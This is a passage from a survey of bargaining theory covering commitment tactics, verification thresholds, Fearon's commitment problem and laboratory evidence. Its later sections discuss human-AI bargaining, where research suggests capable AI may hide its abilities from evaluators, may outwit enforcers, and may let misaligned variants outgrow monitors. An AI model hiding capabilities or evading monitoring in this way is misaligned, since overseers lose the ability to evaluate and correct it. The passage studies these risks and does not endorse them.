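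Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make such commitments. Most available methods are ambiguous or work only sometimes. Both sides may try them, and neither can be sure how firmly the other is bound. Later theorists have concentrated on these two difficulties.

### When both sides try

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) offered a formal model of how commitments cause impasse. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) describes the model's two stages. The parties first announce their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than there is to divide, each party privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, and both then choose whether to do so. They reach no deal if both stand firm.

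Dutta reports Crawford's counterintuitive finding that impasse occurs when high costs of backing down are unlikely, while equilibria without impasse typically exist when such costs are likely.

In a simple game, two parties divide 100, and each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to try to commit to demanding 80. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the other. A party whose attempt fails is as free as if it had never tried, and both parties can see which commitments have held. If one commitment holds, the party that made it gets 80 and the other accepts 20. If both hold, both parties get nothing. If neither holds, they get 50 each.

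An attempt makes a difference to party 1 only if it holds. Suppose party 2 is also attempting. If party 2's commitment fails, party 1's commitment brings it 80 instead of 50, a gain of 30. If party 2's holds as well, party 1 gets nothing instead of the 20 it would have accepted, a loss of 20. Attempting is therefore worthwhile if

30 × (1 − q) > 20 × q,

which is true when q is below 0.6. If party 2 isn't attempting, there is no risk of a clash, so party 1 should attempt whatever the value of q. Below 0.6, then, each party does better by attempting whatever the other does. With q = 0.5, the average payoffs to parties 1 and 2 are as follows.

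| | Party 2 attempts | Party 2 stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 attempts | 37.5 and 37.5 | 65 and 35 |
| Party 1 stays flexible | 35 and 65 | 50 and 50 |

Both sides try to commit, and each expects 37.5 instead of the 50 it could have had if both had stayed flexible. In a quarter of cases, both commitments hold and the talks end in impasse.

When q is above 0.6, each party prefers to stay flexible if the other attempts to commit. With q = 0.8, for example, there is an equilibrium in which only party 1 attempts to commit. Party 1 expects 74, party 2 expects 26, and no talks fail. In another equilibrium, the roles are reversed. Firm commitments can therefore be safer than weak ones, because a party that expects to face a firm commitment has good reason not to attempt its own.

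The parties still have to settle who commits, and both would like to. If nothing decides this for them, each may choose at random whether to try. In that equilibrium, each attempts to commit with probability 0.6/q, 36% of talks fail, and each party's expected payoff is only 32. Avoiding impasse when q is above 0.6 therefore depends on the parties coordinating, which may be hard when they are competing for the larger share.

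The threshold also rises with the demand. It would be 0.2 if the parties could attempt only a commitment to 60, and 0.8 if they could attempt only a commitment to 90. The more one side demands, the less the other loses by risking a clash. If the parties can choose their demands, each therefore wants to claim almost everything, and both attempt to commit unless commitments are practically certain to hold.

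Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen proved a general result of this kind in 2008, for attempts to commit that cost a little to make. If each attempt succeeds with a probability q below 1, both parties attempt to commit and the talks fail with probability q², which is 81% when q is 0.9. If attempts always succeed, one party may take everything, but another possible outcome has a high probability of conflict. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, add that the result depends on commitments being irreversible and on parties making them only before the talks. The result also requires an uncommitted party to accept any offer, however small. A demand for 95 out of 100 is much less attractive if the other party would refuse 5 on principle.

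Even so, the result is important because both parties know everything relevant about each other's preferences and limits. In the previous section, impasse came from private reservation values, but here it comes from the attempt to win a larger share. The survey *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen, 2022) treats the possibility of unavoidable waste as the key finding of this research. More parties can make the problem worse. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) finds that, in a model where everyone must consent, efficient outcomes require few parties and commitments that are likely to bind.

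### Commitments that wear off

A temporary commitment may delay a deal without preventing it. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) study commitments that end at random times. The parties begin with incompatible demands and wait to agree until one of the commitments lapses. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse more quickly.

Miettinen and Perea assume instead that every commitment ends with the current round of offers. For example, a principal might set the minimum share a delegate can accept at one meeting, then give new instructions for the next. The parties then agree immediately, and the responder gets the larger share. The proposer can already choose what to offer, so it has no reason to pay for a commitment. The responder commits to reject anything below the highest share that the proposer would give rather than wait another round. If money loses a tenth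 of its value each round, the proposer ends up with about 47.4 out of 100 and the responder with 52.6, the reverse of their shares in Rubinstein's model.

### Feigned stubbornness

A party that cannot bind itself may still gain if the other side suspects it will never give in. Fanning and Wolitzky's survey *Reputational Bargaining* (2020) distinguishes models that treat commitment as an explicit move from those in which a party is unsure whether the other side can concede at all. Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000) gave the standard model of the second kind.

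They assume that each party has some chance, perhaps a very small one, of being truly stubborn. A stubborn party always demands the same share and rejects anything less. A flexible party can imitate it. Neither side can tell the difference until one concedes, and a party that reveals that it is flexible soon has to accept the other's demand. The talks become a war of attrition, in which each party hopes the other will give in first.

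Suppose two parties are dividing 100 and each demands 60, so that conceding brings 40. Delay costs each of them 1% of the value of a deal per day. Waiting a day therefore costs a party 0.4, and if the other side concedes in the meantime it gains 20. It is indifferent between waiting and conceding when the daily chance of a concession is 2%. In equilibrium, each flexible party concedes just often enough to keep the other's chance at this level. In general, party 1 must concede at the rate

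λ1 = r2 × (1 − a1) / (a1 + a2 − 1),

where a1 and a2 are the two demands as fractions of the total and r2 is party 2's cost of delay. The formula for party 2 is the same with the numbers exchanged.

As time passes without a concession, each party becomes more convinced that the other is stubborn. If each had a 1% chance of being stubborn at the start, this suspicion becomes a certainty after about 230 days, when everyone who was going to concede has done so. Flexible parties expect only 40 each, since they are always willing to concede at once. They lose a fifth of what they could have shared because of the delay.

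A party does much better if it starts with a stronger reputation for stubbornness. Suppose party 1 has a 10% chance of being stubborn and party 2 has only a 1% chance. Abreu and Gul show that the probability of being stubborn must reach 100% for both parties at the same moment, so party 2 has to catch up at the start by conceding immediately with probability 90%. If it doesn't concede then, the chance that it is stubborn rises from 1% to 10%, matching party 1's. A flexible party 1 now expects 58, while a flexible party 2 still expects 40. If party 2 were known not to be stubborn, it would concede at once.

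A greedy demand is a disadvantage in this contest. The more a party claims, the less its opponent loses by waiting, so the opponent will keep waiting even if the party rarely concedes. The party's reputation then grows more slowly. When truly stubborn people are extremely rare and there are many possible demands to imitate, delay disappears and the shares depend only on patience. If party 1 discounts the future at half the rate party 2 does, party 1 can demand two thirds, and party 2 will be in the weaker position if it demands more than the remaining third. Rubinstein's model gives the same division when offers are frequent, although the reasoning is quite different.

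### How alternatives affect commitments

In the war of attrition, a party facing a stubborn opponent can only wait or concede. Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, also let the party leave. They found that if each party would rather take its outside option than accept the other's inflexible demand, both reveal as soon as possible that they are flexible.

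Suppose party 1 might be a stubborn type that demands 80 out of 100, and party 2 has an outside option worth 30. Party 2 will never accept the remaining 20, so it leaves if party 1 convinces it that the demand is final. A flexible party 1 therefore has no reason to pretend to be stubborn. If both parties are flexible, they bargain in the ordinary way and divide the sum about equally. *The power of outside options in the presence of obstinate types* (2022) tests this prediction in the laboratory.

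Under the outside option principle, an alternative worth 30 has no effect on two flexible parties who would otherwise get 50 each. Here it protects party 2, even though party 2 never uses it against a flexible opponent. It only has to be worth more than the 20 that the stubborn demand would leave party 2, so an alternative worth 10 would not help. But if party 1 really is stubborn, party 2 leaves with 30 and the parties lose the rest of the surplus. Compte and Jehiel reach a similar conclusion when only one party has an outside option, or when the options become available only later.

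Moderately better alternatives can also make explicit commitments more dangerous. In the game with commitments to 80, suppose each party would get 10 instead of nothing after a clash. A party that stands firm against a commitment that holds now gets only 10 less than the 20 it would get by accepting, so the value of q below which both parties attempt to commit rises from 0.6 to 0.75. With q = 0.7, the parties previously had an equilibrium in which only one of them attempted to commit and all talks succeeded. Now both attempt it, and 49% of talks end in impasse. A larger improvement in the alternatives can rule out such extreme demands. If each alternative were worth 30, a commitment to 80 would be useless, because the other side would refuse the remaining 20 and leave.

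*'Take it or Leave it' Offers* analyses a negotiator who can pretend that he must walk out unless the other side accepts his demand. Being able to set such a deadline gives him more bargaining power and, in this model, also leads to an efficient deal. A believable threat to leave need not prevent a deal if the other side can respond in time.

Sometimes the offers change what a party would get by leaving. For example, if an arbitrator will split the difference between the last two offers when talks fail, each concession improves the other side's alternative. *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games* (Compte and Jehiel, 2004) shows that this makes parties concede in small steps, because a large concession would give the other side a good reason to stop negotiating and collect the arbitrator's award.

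### When backing down is costly

Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, returns to Schelling's idea that a party is bound because backing down would hurt it. Both parties announce demands. If these are incompatible, each can stick to its demand or accept what the other has left for it. A party that accepts incurs a penalty that grows with the size of its concession. If both stick, they make new demands in the next round, and the old ones no longer bind them. Unlike in Crawford's model, both parties know the penalties in advance.

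This explains why a party shouldn't demand too much. Take a single round in which disagreement is worth nothing and a party incurs a penalty of one unit for each unit it concedes. Party 1 demands 95 out of 100 and party 2 demands 20, so the demands exceed the total by 15. If party 2 backs down, it receives 5 minus a penalty of 15, a net loss of 10, so it would rather have no deal. If party 1 backs down, it receives 80 minus 15, or 65. Party 1 therefore gives in and party 2 gets its 20, because party 1's demand left party 2 too little to make backing down worthwhile.

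In the full model, parties who can avoid needlessly bad outcomes agree at once, and a range of divisions is possible. If they are equally patient and each faces a penalty of one unit for every unit it concedes, party 1's share can be anywhere from a third to two thirds. If the penalty is ten units for each, party 1's share must be between 47.6% and 52.4%. Doubling only party 1's penalty to 20 raises its share to between 64.5% and 67.7%. As penalties become very large, the range narrows to a single division, in which equally patient parties receive shares proportional to their penalties. A more patient party also gets a larger share.

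The limiting division is a version of a rule that the economist Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, which fixes the ratio between the parties' gains. This division can differ from Nash's solution. Suppose two equally patient parties with equal penalties divide 100 chips, which party 1 can exchange for $3 each and party 2 for $1 each. Under Nash's solution, each takes 50 chips. In Dutta's model, party 1 takes 25 and party 2 takes 75, so each receives $75.

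Dutta lists several sources of such penalties, including voters, delegates' incentives, and loss of face. He assumes that a demand binds a party less once a round has ended. The talks between the United States and Canada over Arctic waters from 1985 to 1988, which he cites, support this. Canada's public claim of sovereignty left it little room to compromise at first, but in a later round its negotiators avoided the issue and, in effect, retreated. The assumption would be a poor one for a politician whose opponents keep repeating an old promise.

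### Commitments that rarely hold

Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* considers commitments that almost never bind. Each party announces a proposal and tries to commit to it. The other side sees the attempt but cannot tell whether it succeeded. If the proposals are incompatible, each uncommitted party chooses to insist or compromise. If both compromise, they agree on a point between the proposals.

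Suppose two equally skilled hagglers are dividing 100, and each one's attempt to bind itself succeeds 2% of the time. Each demands 51. A party that insists on its demand gets 51 if the other side is free and nothing if it is bound, for an average of 49.98. A party that compromises gets 50 if the other side is free and 49 if it is bound, which also averages 49.98. Asking for much more would be a mistake, because the other side would probably insist on its own proposal. The parties therefore start slightly apart and nearly always compromise. Both are bound, and the talks fail, in only 0.04% of cases.

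This is far from the extreme demands that Ellingsen and Miettinen predicted in 2008, and much of the difference comes from whether a free party knows that it faces a binding commitment. In the game with commitments to 80, it knows and gives in. In Tatur's model it doesn't know, so it can safely ignore an extreme demand when commitments rarely hold.

As commitments become weaker, the outcome approaches a form of Nash's solution in which each party's weight depends on how often its commitments hold. If party 1's attempts hold three times as often as party 2's, and both care only about the average amount they receive, party 1 gets about 75 out of 100. In Abreu and Gul's model, a threefold difference in the chance of being stubborn stops mattering as stubbornness becomes rare. Tatur also allows the penalty for breaking a commitment to vary. He concludes that the outcome usually depends on how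 often a party faces some penalty, and that a larger penalty often brings no further benefit. In Dutta's model, a larger penalty does benefit the negotiator, so the two models have different implications for how much a union leader should stake on a wage demand.

Tatur's motivating example is the Greek debt negotiation of 2015. On 15 May, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras said his government would not back down on pensions and labour rules. On 13 July he signed a preliminary agreement for an €86 billion rescue that broke almost all of his "red lines". Tatur presumes the government hoped the red lines would improve the eventual compromise, but nobody knows what terms it would have received without them.

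He also cites wage talks in the German state of Baden-Württemberg in the same year, where the union IG Metall asked for 5.5%, employers offered 2.2% and they settled on 3.4%. The compromise fits his account, but the opening positions were too far apart to fit very weak commitments. In the example with 2% attempts, the two demands differ by 2% of the sum in dispute. At that ratio, a gap of 3.3 percentage points would imply that the union and the employers could have agreed on any wage rise in a range 165 points wide. Either their commitments were much stronger, or they had other reasons for starting so far apart.

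## Theory: promises between rivals and deals under shifting power

Parties use the commitments discussed so far to claim a larger share. A party can also commit to holding back if its rival does the same. Such a promise can secure a deal that both sides want but that neither would otherwise keep. The promise is much less reliable when one side is about to become stronger, because that side may soon do better by breaking the deal.

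### Promises that depend on the other side

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, must each decide whether to slow down and spend more time on safety. The table shows what each gets.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3 and 3 | 0 and 4 |
| A races | 4 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

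An unconditional promise doesn't help. If A binds itself to slow, B still does better by racing, and A gets 0. But A can instead promise to slow if B is bound to slow. If B makes the same promise, both slow and get 3. If B refuses, A remains free to race and gets 1, as it would have without the promise. B can no longer get 4, because A slows only when B has given up racing. B therefore chooses between 3 and 1, and mutual slowing is an equilibrium.

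Each promise depends on the other, so the wording has to keep each side from waiting forever for the other to commit first. Two companies could use a contract that takes effect once both have signed. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes an equivalent for AI systems, in which each system cooperates if and only if the other has committed to the same strategy. CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems.

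Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, since a developer gains nothing by signing alone. If signing has a drawback, such as legal fees or the disclosure of secrets, a developer that expects its rival to refuse won't sign. A third developer outside the contract could also race while the other two slow down, so the promise may have to cover every serious competitor.

### How good the verification must be

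The contract assumes that nobody can cheat. Suppose instead that a developer can promise to slow and then race in secret, and that inspectors catch it with probability p. If they do, both developers race and get 1. If they don't, the cheat gets 4. Cheating on an honest rival therefore brings an average of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p,

while keeping the promise brings 3. Honesty pays when p is greater than one third.

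Inspections can thus miss more than half of all cheating and still support the deal. The detection rate needed depends on what the parties stand to gain and lose. A successful cheat gains 1 over keeping the deal, and a discovered cheat ends up 3 worse off than one who gets away with it, so the chance of discovery has to be above 1/3. If a lone racer could get 10, the gain would be 7 and the loss 9, and inspectors would have to catch 78% of cheats. If discovery brought a penalty of 2 as well as a return to racing, the original threshold would fall to 20%.

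Slow inspections also raise the threshold, because the cheat can keep part of its lead. If it gets 2 after discovery, the threshold rises to 50%. If it gets 3 or more, even certain discovery won't deter it. False alarms raise the threshold too. If inspectors wrongly report cheating in 10% of cases where both developers are honest, keeping the promise brings only 2.8 on average, and the threshold rises from 33% to 40%.

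These figures assume that each developer expects the other to be honest. If a developer has doubts, honesty is the better choice only when it is at least (1 − p) / 2p confident that its rival will be honest. That threshold is 75% when p is 40% and falls to 12.5% when p is 80%. Better verification lets less trusting rivals make a deal, even when existing inspections would deter a developer that fully trusted its rival from cheating.

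### When one side is about to grow stronger

Verification shows whether a party is keeping its promise, but it is less useful against a party that will soon be strong enough to break the promise openly. A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and a reason to break it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) explained preventive wars as the result of this problem.

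Suppose two states share an income of 100 a year for three years. In any year, either can start a fight, which costs each side 10 and gives the winner all the remaining income. In the first year, each has a 50% chance of winning. After that, one state's chance falls to 5%.

For the declining state, fighting at once is worth

0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140.

Sharing the income equally for three years would bring each state 150, which both would prefer to fighting. But in the second year, fighting would be worth only 0.05 × 200 − 10 = 0 to the declining state. Its rival could then demand all of the remaining 200, and the declining state could do no better than accept. The most its rival can credibly offer is therefore all of the first year's income, 100. The declining state fights in the first year instead, and the two states together lose 20.

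The declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept. Fearon points out that it can do this even if it doesn't fear a later attack. Neither state is bluffing or mistaken about the other's strength.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a more general condition. Peace fails if the amount one side could secure by fighting increases by more than the surplus from avoiding a fight. In the example, the rising state could secure 140 in the first year and 0.95 × 200 − 10 = 180 in the second. That increase of 40 is larger than the surplus, which is 300 − 140 − 140 = 20. The condition doesn't require the rising state to have all the bargaining power later. Even if it took only the 180 it could secure by fighting, it would leave 20 for its rival, so its best credible offer would be 120, which is still less than the 140 its rival could secure by fighting.

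The same loss of power is less dangerous if it happens slowly. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls to 30% in the second year and to 5% only in the third. Fighting in the second year would then be worth 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to the declining state, so the rising state would have to offer it 50 that year. The rising state can offer 90, 50 and nothing over the three years, which adds up to the 140 the declining state needs.

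Powell showed that the same mechanism can operate without economic or military growth. If attacking first is a large advantage, a state that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike first. If the states are bargaining over a mountain pass, whichever gets it will be stronger in the next round. He also used the theory to explain why Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle, learning more should have made a settlement easier.

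A rising state may avoid the fight by giving up some of its future strength. In the example, it could transfer enough weapons or territory to keep its rival's chance of winning at 25%. Fighting in the second year would then be worth 40 to the rival, so 100 now plus 40 later would be enough to keep the peace. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory sometimes let others gain some too, which reduced the incentive for preventive war.

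Fearon's main historical example, Germany in 1914, is more ambiguous. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and nobody could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans. But Fearon doesn't attribute the First World War to this problem alone, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) object that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state chooses to make. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace prevails. If the state can hide the investment, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence. Verification can therefore both prevent the shift in power and reassure a rival that would otherwise attack on suspicion.

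Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) make a different objection. They argue that existing versions of the commitment problem are incomplete as theories of war. The example above, for instance, assumes that one fight settles everything. But real wars often end in a negotiated peace, and the theory then has to explain why the parties can trust each other at the end when they couldn't at the start.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build AI far more capable than humans, and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before any state succeeds. The argument depends on AI bringing a sudden and lasting military advantage. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, the risk would also depend on whether rivals could see how far each project had progressed.

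### Bargaining between humans and more capable AI

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies the same ideas to humans and AI. "Mutualism" is biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni argues that as AI becomes more capable, humans cannot rely on mutual need to keep the relationship good for them. Some writers hope it will do so whatever the AI's goals are.

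In the model, humanity and AI divide one unit of resources. The AI is fully productive only if humans get enough to maintain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise it produces a fraction θ of its full output. The AI depends on humans completely when θ is 0 and not at all when θ is 1.

An AI that doesn't care about humans will give them at most a share 1 − θ of resources, because that is what their cooperation is worth to it. If it could produce 80% as much without them (θ = 0.8), it would give them at most 20%. AI also makes resources more productive in human hands, so humans need only some of those resources to be as well off as before AI. If productivity triples, they need a third, so both sides can gain only if θ is below two thirds. The AI's capability doesn't affect this condition, because it raises output by the same proportion with and without human help.

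Humans have a second source of leverage if they can damage the AI's output when bargaining fails. At a θ of 80%, the ability to destroy a fifth of the AI's potential output would raise the largest share it would concede from 20% to 40%. If the AI's potential output grew tenfold but humans could do no more damage, that ability would raise the share from 20% to only 22%.

Mohseni's proposition on bargaining power concerns the gap between what humans had before AI and their disagreement payoff, which is what they would get if bargaining failed. The disagreement payoff may be lower, for instance because the AI takes land or energy. Suppose humans would lose half of their pre-AI payoff without a deal. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power, which in this model includes patience, speed and the ability to commit, could then push them down to the remaining half. With a threefold rise in productivity,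 they would get about 13% of the resources. This can happen even if the AI depends completely on humans. Both sides would prefer the deal to no deal, but humans would be worse off than if AI had never existed.

Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A mutually beneficial deal was possible in 62.3% of them without the AI caring about humans at all, but the parties reached one in only 36.8%. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

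The proposition on commitment works like the example of the two states, except that the costly choice is halting AI development instead of fighting. Humans can stop after the first period and keep that period's terms, or continue and bargain with a stronger AI. They stop if they expect worse terms later, even when both sides could gain by continuing. A binding promise from the AI about its later share would prevent such wasteful halts. Mohseni recommends building the means to enforce this promise while humans still have leverage, because the AI may later be able to outwit the enforcers.

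Partial alignment, meaning that the AI gives some weight to human welfare, doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In a numerical example, humans halted wastefully in 65% of the possible later situations when the AI gave their welfare no weight, and in 86% when the weight was 0.8. An AI that gives human welfare more weight offers a better deal in the first period, so humans have more to lose by continuing. The wasteful halts disappeared only when the weight was close to 1.

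A rule that halts any highly capable AI also gives such an AI a reason to hide its abilities. In a related model, aligned and misaligned AIs both hide them if doing so is easy enough and evaluators are unlikely to notice.

Mohseni's result on competition between AI variants resembles the verification threshold. If aligned variants leave humans a third of the resources and misaligned ones leave them nothing, the misaligned ones grow faster unless the chance of detection times the share of resources that monitors confiscate is at least a third. Catching half of the misaligned variants and confiscating 60% of their resources would not be enough, because the expected loss is only 30%.

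The model doesn't show that human leverage will disappear, because Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will need humans less, bargain more effectively and be harder for humans to hurt. The first assumption could be wrong if new kinds of work keep AI dependent on people. The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that humans may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. Mohseni replies that human help must be not only useful but worth more to the AI than the share humans need, and that competition will lower the price of that help if many people can supply it.

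Another objection is that an AI that no longer needs humans may leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that humans would then be no worse off than before AI, but doubts that an AI with unlimited uses for resources would leave them alone. The claim that the AI would have to be almost perfectly aligned also depends on the assumption that its goals are insatiable. If its goals were easier to satisfy, or if human productivity grew as fast as its capability, much less alignment would be enough.

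### Commitment races between AI systems

AI systems may also have to bargain with each other, and they may be able to bind themselves in ways people can't. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worried that this would make them commit too soon. In his argument, an agent that chooses actions only by their expected consequences gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse. When two such agents bargain, each therefore wants to commit first, as in Schelling's examples. Each would benefit from thinking longer but fears that the other will commit in the meantime.

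Two such commitments can clash, like the binding letters Schelling imagined, even if each agent only wants to resist bullying. In Kokotajlo's example, one AI regards any demand above Nash's solution as bullying, while the other applies the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of computing time, and the AI that prefers Nash's solution can use only 50 units while the other can use all 100. Nash's solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives 33.3 to the AI that can use only 50 and 66.7 to the other. If each has bound itself to fight for its preferred solution, they will fight, although both believe they are being fair.

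Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems might not foresee this in time, because the pressure to commit early may act on them before they have thought it through. Brutal threats are rare among people, but Kokotajlo argues that an AI could bind itself by altering its own code and might care less about its reputation. These arguments are reasons for concern, but they don't establish that commitment races are likely. Kokotajlo says he holds the claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is a big one.

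*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could resist such pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and now defends only the narrower claim that the proposal could stop a small overlap between commitments from escalating into disaster.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* explains why greater intelligence may not be enough to prevent conflict. Two systems that use different standards of fairness could try to agree on a common one, but each standard favours one of them, so choosing between them would be another bargaining problem. The article suggests that developers may find agreement easier because they don't yet know which standard would favour their own system, though this advantage would shrink as they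 learned more.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published by the Center in June 2026, provides a framework for these cases. Two AI agents bargaining over a resource first choose the procedures, or programs, that will bargain for them. The programs then report what they demand and what they would do if the talks failed, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. DiGiovanni calls the plan for failed talks an "outside option policy". It is broader than the usual outside option because it can include a threat. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each follows its policy.

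A program can respond to the other side's program. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and at least half otherwise. Before choosing a final program, an agent can make partial commitments, develop new ways of committing, or open and close channels of information. Closing a channel may protect the agent from the other side's early demands, much as Schelling's party gained by being unable to receive messages, but it is risky because the other side may close one too.

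The model doesn't assume that the agents play equilibrium strategies or predict each other correctly, so it allows for the mistakes that Kokotajlo feared. It assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that the agents have no private information, and it leaves out reputation and the developers' own choices. It is a framework for listing what could go wrong, and doesn't estimate how often bargaining would fail.

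### Making a clash less costly

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a remedy that doesn't require the parties to agree on what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties' representatives bargain so that everyone does at least as well as they would have without the change, no matter how the representatives would have played.

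Suppose two companies each send an AI system to divide 100. Each system can insist on 60 or be flexible. If only one insists, its company gets 60 and the other gets 40. If neither does, they get 50 each. If both insist, a conflict leaves each company with 10. The companies agree to replace the conflict with a milder outcome that leaves each with 30, but they instruct their systems to treat this outcome as if it were still worth only 10. The systems should then insist as often as before. Each company gets 20 more than before when both systems insist, and the same as before otherwise.

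Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) state the assumption behind this reasoning in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*: the representatives will play two games in corresponding ways if the games have the same structure and contain no option that is always worse than another. The assumption is plausible for systems that follow their instructions closely, but less so if they can tell the two games apart and respond to the difference.

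The companies themselves have a reason to respond to the milder outcome. In one equilibrium of the example, each system insists a quarter of the time, both insist in 6.25% of cases, and each company gets 47.5 on average. If the milder outcome replaces the costly conflict and behaviour stays the same, the average rises to 48.75. But insisting is now less risky, and the companies may be able to give their systems new instructions. In the corresponding equilibrium, each system insists half the time, both insist in 25% of cases, and the average falls to 45, which is less than the companies got with the costly conflict. The improvement is therefore safe only if the companies can also bind themselves not to bargain more aggressively because of it.

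Oesterheld and Conitzer's proposal was for parties that do not assign probabilities to how their representatives will play. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, extend the idea to parties that do. The parties' programs renegotiate when the original programs would have produced a wasteful outcome, and replace it with one better for both parties.

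Finding an improvement can also be difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found efficient methods for some settings, but proved that in others it is computationally hard even to decide whether an improvement exists. The parties must also adopt any improvement they find, and DiGiovanni warns in a research agenda that AI systems or their overseers might first make commitments that rule out such improvements or weaken the other side's incentive to accept them.

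## Laboratory experiments with people

The models so far predict exactly how much an alternative or a commitment is worth, but these predictions are hard to test in ordinary negotiations. Outsiders rarely know the parties' limits, and a negotiator with a good alternative may also be more skilled or more patient. In a laboratory, experimenters can choose the sum to be divided, assign alternatives at random and tell both sides what they are. If people with better alternatives then consistently get better deals, the alternatives must be the cause.

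The bargainers in these experiments are mostly students who play for small amounts against strangers. In one experiment described below, participants earned an average of about £13 or £19, depending on their role, for a 90-minute session. Bargainers in the laboratory have no board or voters to satisfy and usually don't know who is on the other side. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether and why people respond to alternatives than about how strongly a company or government would respond when billions of dollars or a long relationship is at stake.

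### Two rules for the same alternative

Nash's formula and the outside option principle disagree most about moderate alternatives. If only one party has an alternative, worth 30 out of 100, Nash's formula gives that party 65 and the outside option principle gives it 50. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared the two predictions with what people did. The outside option principle performed well compared with the common practice of using outside options as the disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula.

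This was evidence against the view that any improvement in a party's alternative improves its deal. But it doesn't show why a small alternative has so little effect. Someone who considered equal shares fair, and never thought about whether a threat to leave was credible, would also agree to 50 and 50 when the alternative was worth 30. If it were worth 60, a norm of dividing equally unless that leaves someone with less than their alternative could lead to 60 and 40, as the principle does. To separate strategy from fairness, experiments need to vary the alternatives more finely, or change the procedure while keeping the alternatives the same.

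### Half the predicted response

The economists Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich ran experiments to measure how much a bargainer's result changes when an alternative changes slightly. Each side's alternative was its disagreement payoff, the money it would receive if the two sides made no deal. Under Nash's formula, raising a bargainer's own disagreement payoff by £1 should increase her result by 50p, and raising the other side's by £1 should reduce it by 50p. Adding the sizes of these two effects, in pounds, gives a combined response of 1.

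Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, summarise their first experiment, which they published in 2013. In each round, a random draw gave each bargainer a disagreement payoff between 5% and 45% of the sum. Both knew the sum and both payoffs, so they had all the information they needed to work out the theoretical division. They bargained in one of two games:

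- In the Nash demand game, each names a demand without knowing the other's. If the demands fit within the sum, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get their disagreement payoffs.
- In the unstructured game, they have a fixed time to exchange as many proposals as they like, and the first proposal that either accepts becomes the deal.

In the demand game, a bargainer's own disagreement payoff had an effect of about 0.2 and the opponent's had a slightly smaller effect, so the combined effect was about 40% of the prediction. In the unstructured game, both effects were about 0.3, or 60% of the prediction. Suppose two people divide 100 and have disagreement payoffs of 40 and 10. Nash's formula gives them 65 and 35. The stronger party would get 56 if both effects were 0.2, and 59 if both were 0.3. At 56, it gains 16 over its disagreement payoff, while the weaker party receives 44 and gains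 34.

People responded too little in both early and late rounds, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. Moderate changes in the stakes also made little difference.

Risk aversion should make alternatives matter at least as much as they do to bargainers who care only about the average amount. It therefore doesn't seem to explain a weak response to alternatives, even though a bargainer who fears a breakdown may not dare to use a strong position. Suppose each party's utility is the square root of its money, and each would get 20 out of 100 without a deal. They agree on 50 each. If one party's disagreement payoff rises to 30, Nash's solution gives it 55.5, slightly more than the 55 it would get if both cared only about the average amount. This is because the better payoff is especially valuable to someone who fears ending up with little. Anbarci and Feltovich showed that, for two standard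 forms of risk aversion, the combined response should be 1 or higher.

They also tried a model in which people make mistakes, but costly ones less often. It had mixed success at best. A simple model in which bargainers care about each other's payoffs as well as their own could account for the main results.

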